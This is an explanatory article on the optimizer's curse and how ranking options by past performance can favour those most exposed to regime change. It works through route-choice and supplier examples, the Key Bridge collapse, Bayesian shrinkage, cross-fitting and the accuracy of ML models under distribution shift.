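# Why optimizers concentrate users on the options most fragile under regime change

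## What does it mean for an optimizer to favour fragile options?

A navigation app ranks roads by their recorded travel times and recommends the fastest. A purchasing department ranks suppliers by their prices and delivery records. Both are optimizers, procedures that pick the option with the highest estimated value. The app is also a planner, because it chooses on behalf of other people. The estimates come from data collected under a particular mix of conditions, called the past distribution. An option may rank first because it does well under almost any conditions, or because it depends on something that held throughout the period, such as a bridge being open. A regime change is a lasting change in the conditions that determine how well options perform. If it removes the condition the top-ranked option depended on, that option may lose more than its rivals, and everyone who followed the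 ranking may lose at the same time.

Statisticians, economists, engineers and machine-learning researchers have studied parts of this problem, often under different names. A small example with fixed numbers helps keep the parts separate.

### Three routes to work

Suppose a group of drivers can reach the city by a bridge, a valley road or a ring road. The group is too small for its members to slow each other down.

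| Route | Minutes, bridge open | Minutes, bridge closed | Fall | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 30 | 120 | 90 | 30 + 90p |
| Valley road | 36 | 45 | 9 | 36 + 9p |
| Ring road | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A route's calm value is what it is worth while past conditions last, and its shock value is what it is worth after the regime change. Both are in minutes here, so lower is better. Fragility is the loss of value from calm to shock. Exposure is how strongly an option's value depends on the condition that the regime change removes, in this case the open bridge. The valley road gets busier when the bridge closes, but it has slack, meaning spare lanes that are idle in calm conditions and absorb most of the diverted traffic. The 120-minute figure for the bridge applies to a driver who has already committed to it.

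A planner whose data contain no closures has only the first column to work with. It recommends the bridge to every driver.

Let p be the probability that a trip falls in a period when the bridge is closed. The bridge and the valley road take equally long on average when 30 + 90p = 36 + 9p, which gives p = 6/81, or about 7.4%. The bridge is fastest on average when p is below 7.4%, the valley road when p is between 7.4% and 44%, and the ring road when p is above 44%.

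How much we can learn about p from a clean record depends on how closures happen. If they came and went independently from day to day, 39 open days in a row would have only a one-in-twenty chance at p = 7.4%, so a few months of open days would be enough to rule out a p that high. But if closures are lasting, ten years of open days may all belong to one regime, and they then give little information about how often regimes end.

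The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore had a record of this kind. It opened in 1977 and collapsed in March 2024, when the containership *Dali* lost power and struck a pier. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, then ran a standard risk calculation that the bridge's owner had never done and was not legally required to do. NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) puts the yearly probability of collapse from a ship strike at 0.002921, almost 30 times the accepted threshold for a bridge of that importance. Yet inspectors had found the structure in satisfactory condition in 2021 and 2023. Even if the risk had been that high since it opened, the bridge would have had about an 87% chance of going 47 years without such a collapse. A ship with about a tenth of the *Dali*'s displacement did hit a pier in 1980, but the pier's fender stopped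 it and the damage was minor.

The fall from calm to shock value is a simple measure of fragility. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) gives a more general one that needs no named shock. It defines s⁻ as the average shortfall of an outcome below some central level, and ξ as the part of that shortfall that comes from very bad outcomes, those below a stress level K. Fragility is the derivative ∂ξ/∂s⁻, the rate at which extreme losses grow as dispersion on the bad side grows. This measure suits a coffee cup or a bank, for which nobody can list the possible shocks. Where the shock is known, the fall is easier to use, and it also gives the rate at which the average outcome worsens as p rises. Each percentage point added to p delays the bridge driver by 0.9 minutes on average and the valley driver by 0.09.

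### Three separate claims

The statement that optimizers concentrate users on fragile options combines three claims. The first, disappointment, is that the chosen option does worse on average than its estimate, because the highest estimate tends to be partly luck. The second, exposure, is that options that win on past data tend to depend more than others on conditions that may end. The third is that a shared ranking raises concentration, the share of people assigned to the same option or to options that fail together.

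Each can be true when the other two are false. Suppose three roads do not depend on the bridge and all average 36 minutes in the long run. A driver who times each for a week and picks the fastest has probably picked one that had a good week, and will find it slower than expected afterwards. No shock is involved, and drivers spread out over the three roads because different drivers find different roads fastest.

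Exposure can occur alone if every driver has a separate bridge and knows the calm travel times exactly. Each driver then chooses the route that would lose most in a closure. The trip takes the expected 30 minutes for as long as calm lasts, and one closure strands only one driver. Concentration can also occur alone. If everyone knew that p was 50%, a shared ranking would put all the drivers on the ring road, which takes 40 minutes as estimated and does not depend on the bridge.

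The three-route example cannot support the exposure claim, because the fastest route in it is the most exposed by assumption. If the ring road had always taken 28 minutes, the same optimizer would have sent everyone to the safest route. Supporting the claim requires a reason why high past value and exposure should go together, and a formal condition for when they do.

Concentration changes the pattern of losses more than their average. Suppose p, the chance that a bridge closes on a given day, is 5%, and each of 1,000 drivers loses 90 minutes if their bridge closes. If each driver uses a separate bridge and the bridges close independently, about 50 people are late on a typical day. If they all use the same bridge, all 1,000 are late on 5% of days and none on other days. The average loss is 4,500 minutes a day in both cases. The difference matters when detours, emergency services or employers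 can handle 50 late people but not 1,000.

Crowding on a few routes is also poor evidence that a planner caused it. *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025) describes traffic as typically concentrated in a few corridors, with highways and ring roads attracting drivers. Habit can produce this pattern. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) considers a manager who recommends evacuation routes but cannot enforce them. The recommendations are meant to spread residents out, but those who distrust the advice fall back on roads they know, which often converge on the same corridors. Showing that a ranking concentrates users therefore requires comparing their choices with what they would have done without it.

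### Falling furthest and ending up worst

In the table, the bridge has both the largest fall and the longest trip during a closure, but a small change to the example separates these two properties. Suppose drivers hear about a closure before they leave home, and those who planned to use the bridge take the ring road instead. The bridge plan now takes 30 minutes normally and 40 during a closure. Its fall of 10 minutes is still the largest of the three, but on a closure day its users arrive sooner than anyone who stays on the valley road. Its expected time is 30 + 10p, which is less than the valley road's 36 + 9p for every possible p, so the plan with the largest fall is the best one however often the bridge closes.

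Studies of prediction models do not always distinguish between how far a model's score drops when conditions change and how high the score is afterwards. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) re-analyses 1.35 million loan records from the lender LendingClub, scoring models by how well they separate good loans from bad (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The model with the highest training score, 0.720, also had the largest drop, 0.039, under changed economic conditions. The paper chooses the best model by the smallest drop, not by the score after the change. By that criterion, a model that stayed at 0.60 would beat one that fell from 0.72 to 0.68, although a lender would want the second.

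The pattern is also partly arithmetic, since an option with little value can't lose much. Baweja (2026), in *Anticipating the Optimism Gap*, tested thirteen detectors of interference with satellite navigation, mostly on synthetic data, and weakened the interference to see how far the detection scores dropped. The drop averaged 0.030 for one kind of faked signal and 0.011 for another that was hard to detect from the start. Some detectors that were already close to chance did not get worse.

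According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), models that are more accurate on familiar data tend to be more accurate on shifted data too, though some benchmarks are exceptions and its own test found no strong correlation. The ranking seems to reverse only in special circumstances. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced a reversal with images of coloured digits, in which colour predicted the label better in training than in testing. When many training labels were wrong, models with higher accuracy on the training distribution had lower accuracy on the test images. When few were wrong, the usual order held. So if a past winner's performance falls more than its rivals' does, that doesn't prove a rival would have been the better choice.

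### Commitment

The bridge ends up worst only if drivers lose a lot of time leaving it after it closes. Commitment is how much a user loses by leaving an option after the shock, and the break-even probability is very sensitive to it. If a closure makes the trip take 120 minutes, the bridge stops being best once the probability of closure reaches 7.4%. If drivers could turn around sooner and arrive in 60 minutes, it would remain best up to about 29%.

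When a bridge closes for a long time, someone who chooses a route each morning is delayed once and takes another road the next day, but someone who chose a house because of the bridge has a longer commute every day. Capital News Service (2025) interviewed people around Baltimore a year after the bridge collapse. Pam Moffett, who works at the University of Maryland, would not have bought a house so far from work without the bridge. Her two-hour round trip nearly doubled, and she now rents a room near the campus for $650 a month. Robert Bunce had taken a job partly because it was eight minutes away, and getting there now takes him at least an hour.

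*The traffic and behavioral effects of the I-35W Mississippi River bridge collapse* (Zhu, Levinson and colleagues) reports that the 2007 collapse in Minneapolis interrupted about 140,000 daily trips and that traffic took several weeks to settle. But the University of Minnesota's *Of road networks and travel patterns* reports that most drivers saw no change in travel time once they had found another route. The Key Bridge carried far fewer vehicles, about 39,000 on a weekday. The two cities have different road networks, so commitment cannot explain all of the difference in harm between the two collapses. Still, the number of people using an option is a poor guide to how much harm its loss will do.

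Organizations also commit to choices. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) studies decisions that were optimized once and then kept because changing them is costly. It uses regret to determine when such a decision should be reconsidered. Regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result available under the conditions that occurred. Many changes in the data don't affect it. If roadworks added five minutes to all three routes, that would be a distribution shift (any difference between the conditions in the data and those in which a choice is used), but the bridge would still be the best route. A regime change is a lasting distribution shift, and it too does harm only if it changes which option is best or how far the chosen one falls short of the best.

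### When the fragile option is the right one

If closures are rare enough, choosing the bridge is correct, and it remains correct on the day the bridge closes. For the Baltimore bridge, a yearly probability of 0.002921 means about one collapse in 340 years. The Maryland Transportation Authority expects to open the replacement in late 2030, and Gardner (2026), in *The Key Bridge rebuild gets a new workspace — and a squishier deadline*, still gives 2030 as the target for now, so one collapse removes the crossing for more than six years. The bridge would therefore be closed just under 2% of the time, counting only ship strikes. That is well below 7.4%, so with the travel times of the example, even a driver who faced the 120 minutes on every day of the closure would have been right to rely on a bridge with 30 times the accepted risk. The owner faced a different decision, about protecting the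 piers and the people on the bridge, and average commuting time has little bearing on it.

An average also gives every minute equal weight. A driver who would lose a job after a month of two-hour trips should switch to the valley road while p is still below 7.4%.

The price of robustness is the calm value given up in return for protection against change. It is 6 minutes a trip for the valley road and 10 for the ring road. At p = 2%, a valley driver spends on average about 4.4 minutes more per trip than a bridge driver, but loses much less time in a closure. A planner that knows nothing about p might instead choose the route with the smallest maximum regret. The maximum regret is 80 minutes for the bridge (120 in a closure, against 40 for the ring road), 10 for the ring road and 6 for the valley road, so the planner would choose the valley road.

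Most planners know something about p but not its exact value. They can express this knowledge as an ambiguity set, the set of probability distributions they want to protect against. In the example, this is a range for p. A planner that guards against any p from 0 to 10% compares the routes at the worst case, 10%, where the bridge averages 39 minutes and the valley road 36.9, and recommends the valley road. If it can justify narrowing the range to 0 to 5%, the worst-case averages are 34.5 minutes for the bridge and 36.45 for the valley road, and it recommends the bridge.

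## Why does the best-looking option disappoint even when nothing changes?

The driver who times three roads for a week each picks the fastest, but all three average 36 minutes in the long run. If a week's average misses the long-run average with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the lowest of the three weekly averages will be about 34.3 minutes, and the driver will expect a commute of that length. The commute will actually average 36 minutes, so the forecast is 1.7 minutes too low even though the timings were unbiased and no road changed.

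*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this disappointment is to be expected whenever someone ranks options by imperfect estimates, picks the top one and takes its estimate at face value. Even if each estimate is unbiased, selection introduces bias, because the option with the highest estimate is likely to have an error in its favour. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) notes that a naive estimate of what the decision is worth will therefore be too optimistic. The decision itself need not be bad, and the driver could not have chosen better, since the roads are equal.

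### A short proof

Let μᵢ be the true value of option i and Vᵢ its estimate, with higher values being better (for a commute, count minutes saved). The estimates are unbiased, which means that if someone repeated the measurements many times, the average of each Vᵢ would equal μᵢ. Call the option with the highest estimate w, for winner, and the option with the highest true value b, for best. Then

V_w − μ_w ≥ V_b − μ_w ≥ V_b − μ_b.

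The first step holds because the winner's estimate is at least as high as any other, and the second because no option has a higher true value than b. The winner may differ from one repetition to the next, but b is always the same option, so V_b − μ_b averages zero over many repetitions. The average of V_w − μ_w, which is the expected disappointment, therefore cannot be negative. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives this proof and adds that the average is zero only if the best option is certain to win.

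The proof assumes only that the estimates are unbiased. Their errors can follow any distribution, be correlated, and be larger for some options than for others.

### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's first example, three options each have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is below zero only if all three are, which has a probability of 1/8. In general, if F(v) is the probability that one estimate is below v, the probability that the highest of the three is below v is F(v)³. The mean of the highest estimate is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. Since the true value is zero, this is also the expected disappointment. It is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so a standard deviation of 2 minutes produced a gap of 1.7 minutes.

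The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a diminishing rate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the original figures: 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The figure is about 2 for 30 options and about 3.2 for a thousand, and the expected maximum of n such errors never exceeds √(2 ln n). An optimizer that searches a thousand equally good options therefore overstates the value of its winner by only about twice as much as one that searches ten.

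These figures assume independent errors. Smith and Winkler also consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the option with the higher estimate disappoints on average. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average disappointment is zero. Shared errors don't favor either option, just as a slow stopwatch shortens the recorded times of two equally fast roads by the same amount.

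The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler gave three options true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and kept the errors at a standard deviation of 1. A mistake in their simulation made the published disappointments too small, and *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them.

| Separation Δ | Disappointment as published in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best option |
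|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The correction matters even when the options clearly differ. At Δ = 2, the optimizer picks the best option 92% of the time but still overstates the value of its pick by a fifth of a standard deviation. The best option loses mainly when its estimate happens to be low, so the winner's average excludes those low estimates and keeps the high ones.

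Some of the disappointment comes from choosing the wrong option and some from an inflated forecast. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) show that the winner's disappointment is the sum of two amounts. The first is how far its estimate exceeds the value of the truly best option, and the second is regret, or how far its actual value falls short of that best option's. If two roads average 36 and 37 minutes, and their estimates have the same 2-minute errors as before, the road that looks faster is estimated to take 35.3 minutes on average but actually takes 36.4. Of that gap of about 1.06 minutes, 0.70 is excess optimism about the best road and 0.36 is regret from sometimes picking the slower one.

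### Noisy estimates and short records

So far all the estimates have been equally noisy. When some are noisier than others, the optimizer favours the noisy ones and can pick a worse option as a result. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins with an estimate printed on each. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors: 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Five of these nine labels are higher than 50, and whoever takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins.

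An option whose value is known precisely can rank below equally good options whose values are less certain. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them, one of whom knows its value exactly. That bidder makes the highest estimate only if the other nine all underestimate the value, which happens once in 512 auctions. The same arithmetic applies to ten equally good suppliers if one has a record long enough to make the estimate of its quality almost exact.

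The length of a record matters because the error of an average over n independent observations is proportional to 1/√n. If single trips vary with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, the average of five trips has an error of 2.7 minutes, and the average of 500 trips has an error of 0.27 minutes. A ranking that ignores this will have options with short records, such as recently opened roads and newly hired suppliers, at both ends, and an optimizer chooses only from the top.

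A record can also be long but unrepresentative, like the bridge's years of open days. The 1/√n rule holds only if each observation is an independent draw from the conditions in which people will use the option. If the record omits some of those conditions, the estimate can be biased, and more observations of the same kind do not reduce that bias.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the planner knew beforehand, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the true values of options of this kind are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ (the prior), and option i's estimate has a normal error with standard deviation σᵢ. The best guess of its true value, the posterior mean, is then

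αᵢVᵢ + (1 − αᵢ)m, where αᵢ = τ² / (τ² + σᵢ²).

A precise estimate has an α near 1 and hardly moves. A noisy one moves most of the way to m.

Suppose travel times on roads across the city average 37 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2. A driver has timed road A on a few days and found an average of 33 minutes, with an error of 3. Road B has months of data, with an average of 35 and an error of 0.5. For A, the weight on the measured average, α, is 4/(4 + 9), or 0.31, which gives a corrected time of 35.8 minutes. For B, α is 0.94 and the corrected time is 35.1, so B now ranks ahead of A. If both errors had been the same size, the correction would have raised both estimates and left A ahead.

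Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the expected disappointment, provided the prior is right. The posterior mean is the average true value across all the cases that would have produced the same estimates. The planner's choice depends only on those estimates, so knowing which option won adds no information about its error. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that these choices are also at least as good, on average, as choices based on raw estimates. But the guarantee no longer holds if the planner's prior differs from the distribution that generated the true values. If the planner assumes a far too wide spread of true values, α is close to 1 for every option and most of the expected disappointment remains.

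*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested the remedy on 167 Meta experiments that the company later repeated with the same treatment on new samples. The prior spread came from earlier experiments. Shrinking all results by the formula above cut the average distance between estimate and replication by 12% compared with taking results at face value. A version that shrinks extreme results less cut it by 21%, because the plain formula had pulled some truly large effects too far down. Part of the remaining distance comes from noise in the replications. The modified version's correction fades to nothing as results become more extreme, which helps when huge effects are real but leaves extreme flukes almost uncorrected.

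Shrinkage is enough when a company tests many different changes and launches those that pass, but the posterior means need further adjustment if it tests a single change several times and keeps only the successful tests.

### Which correction for which aim

Removing bias from a forecast can conflict with choosing the better option, so a method that helps with one can harm the other. Berman and colleagues compared the main corrections in simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 participants. In the table, d is the true difference between the options divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes.

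| Aim | Equal options (d = 0) | Small or moderate difference (d = 0.2 to 0.5) | Large difference (d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased forecast for the chosen option | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
| Unbiased estimate of the best option's value | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| Lowest regret | Makes no difference | No correction | No correction |

Cross-fitting splits the data in two, picks the winner on one half and estimates its value on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. The bootstrap draws many artificial samples from the data to estimate how much chance alone raises the maximum, then subtracts that amount from the winner's estimated value.

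Splitting the data makes forecasts unbiased because the errors that influenced the choice don't affect the estimate, but it leaves less data for choosing. In the example with roads of 36 and 37 minutes, a driver who chooses using half the timings and saves the rest for forecasting has an expected regret of 0.40 minutes, compared with 0.36 when using all the timings to choose. So a planner that only has to send people to the best road should rank the roads using all the data, while one that must give an arrival time should correct its forecast.

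Berman and colleagues also ran a simulation with more options and many effects of zero, calibrated to real experiments on the testing platform Optimizely. Cross-fitting was again best at removing bias from the forecast for the chosen option, and ranking on all the data had the lowest regret. Bayesian shrinkage had the smallest squared errors. For confidence intervals, they recommend their own method, adaptive empirical likelihood.

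### Gains that exist only in the model

These recommendations apply when planners can measure each option's average directly. Many planners instead choose among combinations that the data barely cover, such as a particular refugee in a particular city, and fill the gaps with a predictive model. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found 55 papers in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported an improvement. In 53 of them, the reported improvement was calculated with the same type of model that had produced the decision, and in 35 with the very same model.

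Bastani and colleagues prove that none of the usual defences of an optimizer's prediction is sufficient, even in combination. These defences are that the model is accurate and stable, that the historical assignment was random, that the model is flexible enough to contain the truth, and that separate data were used for evaluation. To illustrate one of their two constructions, suppose the outcome rises in a straight line with the size of a treatment, from 0 at no treatment to 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, and then drops back to 0 at the full dose. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data with randomly assigned doses, fits very well, with a typical error of less than 6 points. Splitting the data changes nothing because both halves give the same line. The optimizer picks the full dose, for which the line predicts 99.5 but the actual outcome is 0.

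Even without noise, the model in this example is wrong in one small region, and the optimizer chooses options there because the error makes them look good. The second construction shows that shrinkage can create such errors. Nearly all past refugees went to the same one of two cities, so the data cannot separate the general effect of a personal trait from its effect in that city. Ridge regression, a standard form of shrinkage, divides the effect between the two, so the model predicts a benefit from matching people to cities that does not exist. This does not contradict Smith and Winkler, because ridge regression is equivalent to using a normal prior centred on zero, and that prior is wrong here.

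To see how large the effect could be in practice, Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee resettlement in 43 American locations, modelled on a published study. They generated employment outcomes so that no assignment could raise the overall employment rate when every location was full. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, optimized the placement of another 1,000 and applied the published evaluation method. The method produced estimated gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% that real studies had reported.

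The simulation shows that the method can report gains where there are none, but it doesn't show whether the real matching programmes work. The size of the false gains also varied with the type of model and the settings. According to Bastani and colleagues, the team behind one of the programmes has since produced estimates that do not rely on a model, to better support its gains. A valid alternative uses only the refugees who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them, and weights each by how unlikely that placement was. With 43 locations there are few such refugees, and the estimates varied too much to confirm or refute a gain. Bastani and colleagues therefore favour methods that search for an improvement that can be verified with the data, even if a larger one looks possible.

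### Why a corrected estimate still misses a regime change

The shrinkage formula barely changes the estimated travel time for the bridge in the three-route example. Ten years of working days give about 2,500 trips, averaging 30 minutes. If single trips vary by 6 minutes, the standard error of that average is 0.12 minutes. With the same citywide prior, α is 0.996 and the corrected travel time is about 30.03 minutes, an increase of less than two seconds. But if the bridge is closed 2% of the time in the long run, the true average is 31.8 minutes.

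Both inputs to the formula come from the period when the bridge was open. The error σ describes how traffic varied from day to day, and the prior describes how roads differed from each other. A longer record from that period reduces σ and brings α closer to 1, so the formula corrects less, no matter how likely a closure is.

Bayes' rule can account for a closure, and a planner whose prior includes a 2% chance of one will get 31.8 minutes. But that 2% has to come from outside the travel records, for instance from a ship-strike calculation like the one for the Baltimore bridge.

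The other corrections have the same limit. Cross-fitting checks one half of the data from a calm period against the other half. Meta's replications tested treatments on new people soon enough for conditions to be similar. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive a formula that removes most of the optimistic bias without splitting the data. In a test with a 40-asset portfolio, its estimates tracked true performance more closely than five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a fifth of the data. The derivation assumes that the data are independent draws from the same distribution that will determine future results.

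## When does a high past value signal exposure to shocks?

Even when a planner's record is long enough to remove luck from its ranking, the top-ranked option may owe its high value in calm periods to a condition that a regime change removes. A small model illustrates when the top-ranked option is likely to be exposed to a shock, and when that exposure makes it a bad choice during the shock. The model's numbers are not estimates for any real system.

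Each option has a quality a and an exposure b. Across options, a and b are independent and follow standard normal distributions (mean 0, standard deviation 1). An option's calm value V and shock value S are

V = a + cb

S = a − kb.

Here c is the value that one unit of exposure adds in calm times, and the positive number k is the value that it removes in the shock. Quality counts equally in both regimes. Values are measured relative to the average option in each regime, so the model leaves out losses common to all options, which would not change any comparison between them.

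The fall from calm to shock value is V − S = (c + k)b, so the most exposed option is also the most fragile if c + k is positive. A negative fall means the option loses less than the average option.

### Two conditions

A ranking by V favours exposed options if V and b tend to be high together. Their covariance is c, because a is independent of b and b has a variance of 1. If c + k is positive, choosing on V therefore favours fragile options exactly when c is positive, even if c is small. The size of k affects how far the winner falls but not whether it tends to be exposed.

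A fragile winner may still be a good option to hold in the shock. That depends on the covariance of calm and shock value:

Cov(V, S) = Var(a) − ck Var(b) = 1 − ck.

If ck is above 1, the covariance is negative. Options with high calm values then have low shock values on average, and the winner does worse in the shock than an option picked at random. If ck is below 1, the winner does better than a random option in both regimes, even though it falls further than average when c is positive.

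The size of these effects follows from a result by David and Galambos on ranked pairs of normal variables. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (Pham, 2020) uses the same result to speed up searches in recommender systems. Let m be the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Picking the option with the highest V raises the expected value of any variable correlated with V by m times its covariance with V, divided by the standard deviation of V. This gives three formulas for the chosen option.

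| Winner's expected | Formula | c = 1, k = 3, 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Calm value | m√(1 + c²) | 3.55 |
| Exposure | mc/√(1 + c²) | 1.77 |
| Shock value | m(1 − ck)/√(1 + c²) | −3.55 |

With c = 1, quality and exposure contribute equally to calm value, so each accounts for 1.77 of the winner's 3.55. In the shock, the winner keeps the 1.77 from quality, but its exposure subtracts three times 1.77, which leaves −3.55. A random option has an expected value of zero in both regimes. By symmetry, the option with the lowest calm value has an expected shock value of +3.55.

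These are averages over many sets of 100 options. In a single set, the winner's shock value varies around −3.55 with a standard deviation of about 2.9, and the winner does worse in the shock than another option picked at random about 80% of the time. The best option in the shock has an expected shock value of 7.93, so the planner's expected regret is about 11.5.

### Searching harder and measuring better

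The table below repeats the calculation for 10 and 1,000 options and adds a milder shock with k = 0.5. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the expected maxima for 10 and 100 options, and an integral in Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the one for 1,000.

| Options | Expected maximum m | Calm value | Exposure | Shock value, k = 3 | Shock value, k = 0.5 |
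|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | −2.18 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | −3.55 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −4.58 | 1.15 |

When c is positive, searching more options always increases the winner's exposure. With k = 3, each unit of calm value the winner gains from a larger search lowers its shock value by one unit. With k = 0.5, searching more options raises the winner's value in both regimes. The winner among 100 options still falls by 2.66 in the shock, from 3.55 to 0.89, but it beats another option picked at random about 72% of the time.

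Better measurement has a similar effect. Suppose the planner's estimates of V have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 options, c = 1 and k = 3, the winner's estimate averages 4.34 but its calm value averages only 2.90, the disappointment Smith and Winkler described. Its expected exposure is 1.45 and its expected shock value is −2.90. If a longer calm record removes the errors, the expected calm value rises to 3.55 and the expected shock value falls to −3.55. The shock value falls because the errors had made the planner's choice partly random, and random choice doesn't favour exposed options.

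Whether the planner should care depends on how often the shock regime applies. If it applies a fraction p of the time, a unit of exposure is worth 1 − 4p on average when c = 1 and k = 3, so exposure raises average value when p is below 25%. At p = 5%, the winner on calm value among 100 options has an average value of 3.19, and a planner that knew p and ranked accordingly would get 3.21, so ignoring the shock loses very little if only the average matters. Once p is above about 15%, a planner would do better to rank on quality alone than on calm value, if it could observe quality separately.

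### Differences in quality protect the planner

The threshold for ck is 1 only if options vary as much in quality as in exposure. If quality and exposure have standard deviations σ_a and σ_b, the covariance of V and S is σ_a² − ckσ_b², and the winner does worse than a random option in the shock when ck exceeds σ_a²/σ_b².

Suppose all the candidates have passed the same quality checks, and their quality varies with a standard deviation of only 0.5. The threshold for ck drops to 0.25, so the mild shock with c = 1 and k = 0.5 is now above it. The candidate with the highest calm value out of 100 now has an expected shock value of −0.56 instead of 0.89, even though the reward for exposure and the severity of the shock are unchanged. When candidates are nearly equal in quality, their calm values differ mostly because of exposure, so exposure largely determines the ranking.

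### Why the winner is usually not the most fragile option

The most exposed of 100 options has an expected exposure of 2.51, compared with 1.77 for the winner at c = 1. Since quality is independent of exposure, the most exposed option has average quality, and its expected calm value is 2.51. Some option with a little less exposure and much better quality usually has a higher calm value.

*why the tails come apart*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains this with a model of the same form, in which wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are three above. The larger group is more likely to include someone who is also very conscientious, and that person is the richest.

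The correlation between calm value and exposure is c/√(1 + c²), or 0.71 at c = 1. With two options, the winner is then the more exposed one 75% of the time. In Gwern's simulations, the same option has an even chance of being top on both variables when the correlation is 0.70 for six options, 0.73 for seven and 0.91 for 100. At c = 1, the winner is therefore more likely than not to be the most fragile option only if there are six options or fewer. With 100 options, c would have to be about 2.2 for an even chance. But even at c = 1, the winner among 100 options is on average more exposed than about 92% of them, so a planner can avoid the single most fragile option and still choose a very fragile one.

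This result depends on the normal distribution. In *On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants*, Khorrami Chokami and Kratz (2023) study how the highest-ranked options on one variable compare with the maximum of another. A central quantity in their analysis is the upper-tail dependence coefficient, the probability that one variable exceeds a high percentile given that the other exceeds the same percentile of its own distribution, in the limit as the percentile approaches 100. This coefficient is zero for two normal variables with a correlation below 1. But if quality is normal and exposure has a heavy tail, one option often has far more exposure than all the others. When c is positive, that option will usually also have the highest calm value, so the winner will often be the most fragile option.

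### When selection is neutral or protective

At c = 0, calm value equals quality. The winner of 100 is expected to have average exposure and a value of 2.51 in both regimes. Its exposure may still be high by chance, but the ranking does not make that more likely. The next table keeps k at 3 and varies c.

| c | Winner's exposure | Calm value | Shock value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.49 | 2.56 | 3.93 |
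| 0 | 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 2.56 | 0.98 |
| 1/3 | 0.79 | 2.64 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 3.55 | −3.55 |

Raising c from −0.2 to 0.2 leaves the winner's calm value unchanged but lowers its shock value from 3.93 to 0.98. A planner that has only data on its winners' performance in calm conditions can't distinguish these cases.

Selection is protective whenever c is between −k and 0. If c were below −k, exposure would reduce value more in calm conditions than in the shock, and options with low b would fall instead. A slightly negative c is plausible where well-run options do better in both regimes. For example, a supplier that maintains its machines has fewer delays in an ordinary month and may also recover faster from a power cut.

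Suppose quality and exposure have a correlation r in the model. The covariance between calm value and exposure is then c + r, so the ranking favours fragile options only if c + r is positive. For example, exposure might bring a small reward of c = 0.2 because a supplier without spare stock can charge less. If better suppliers also tend to be less exposed, with r = −0.3, the sum is −0.1, and choosing on past performance makes the planner slightly safer. A ranking therefore favours fragility only if the most exposed options do better in calm conditions overall, including the effects of all their other differences, and finding one benefit of exposure is not enough to show this.

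### Prediction models before and after a shift

Machine-learning researchers can check these conditions directly by scoring the same models on familiar data and on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found strong positive correlations between the two scores across many model designs, training-set sizes and training durations. Their tests included photographs, satellite images and wildlife images. A positive correlation corresponds to ck below 1 in the model above. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) derives conditions under which the two scores rise together, so that developers can safely choose between models by their performance on familiar data.

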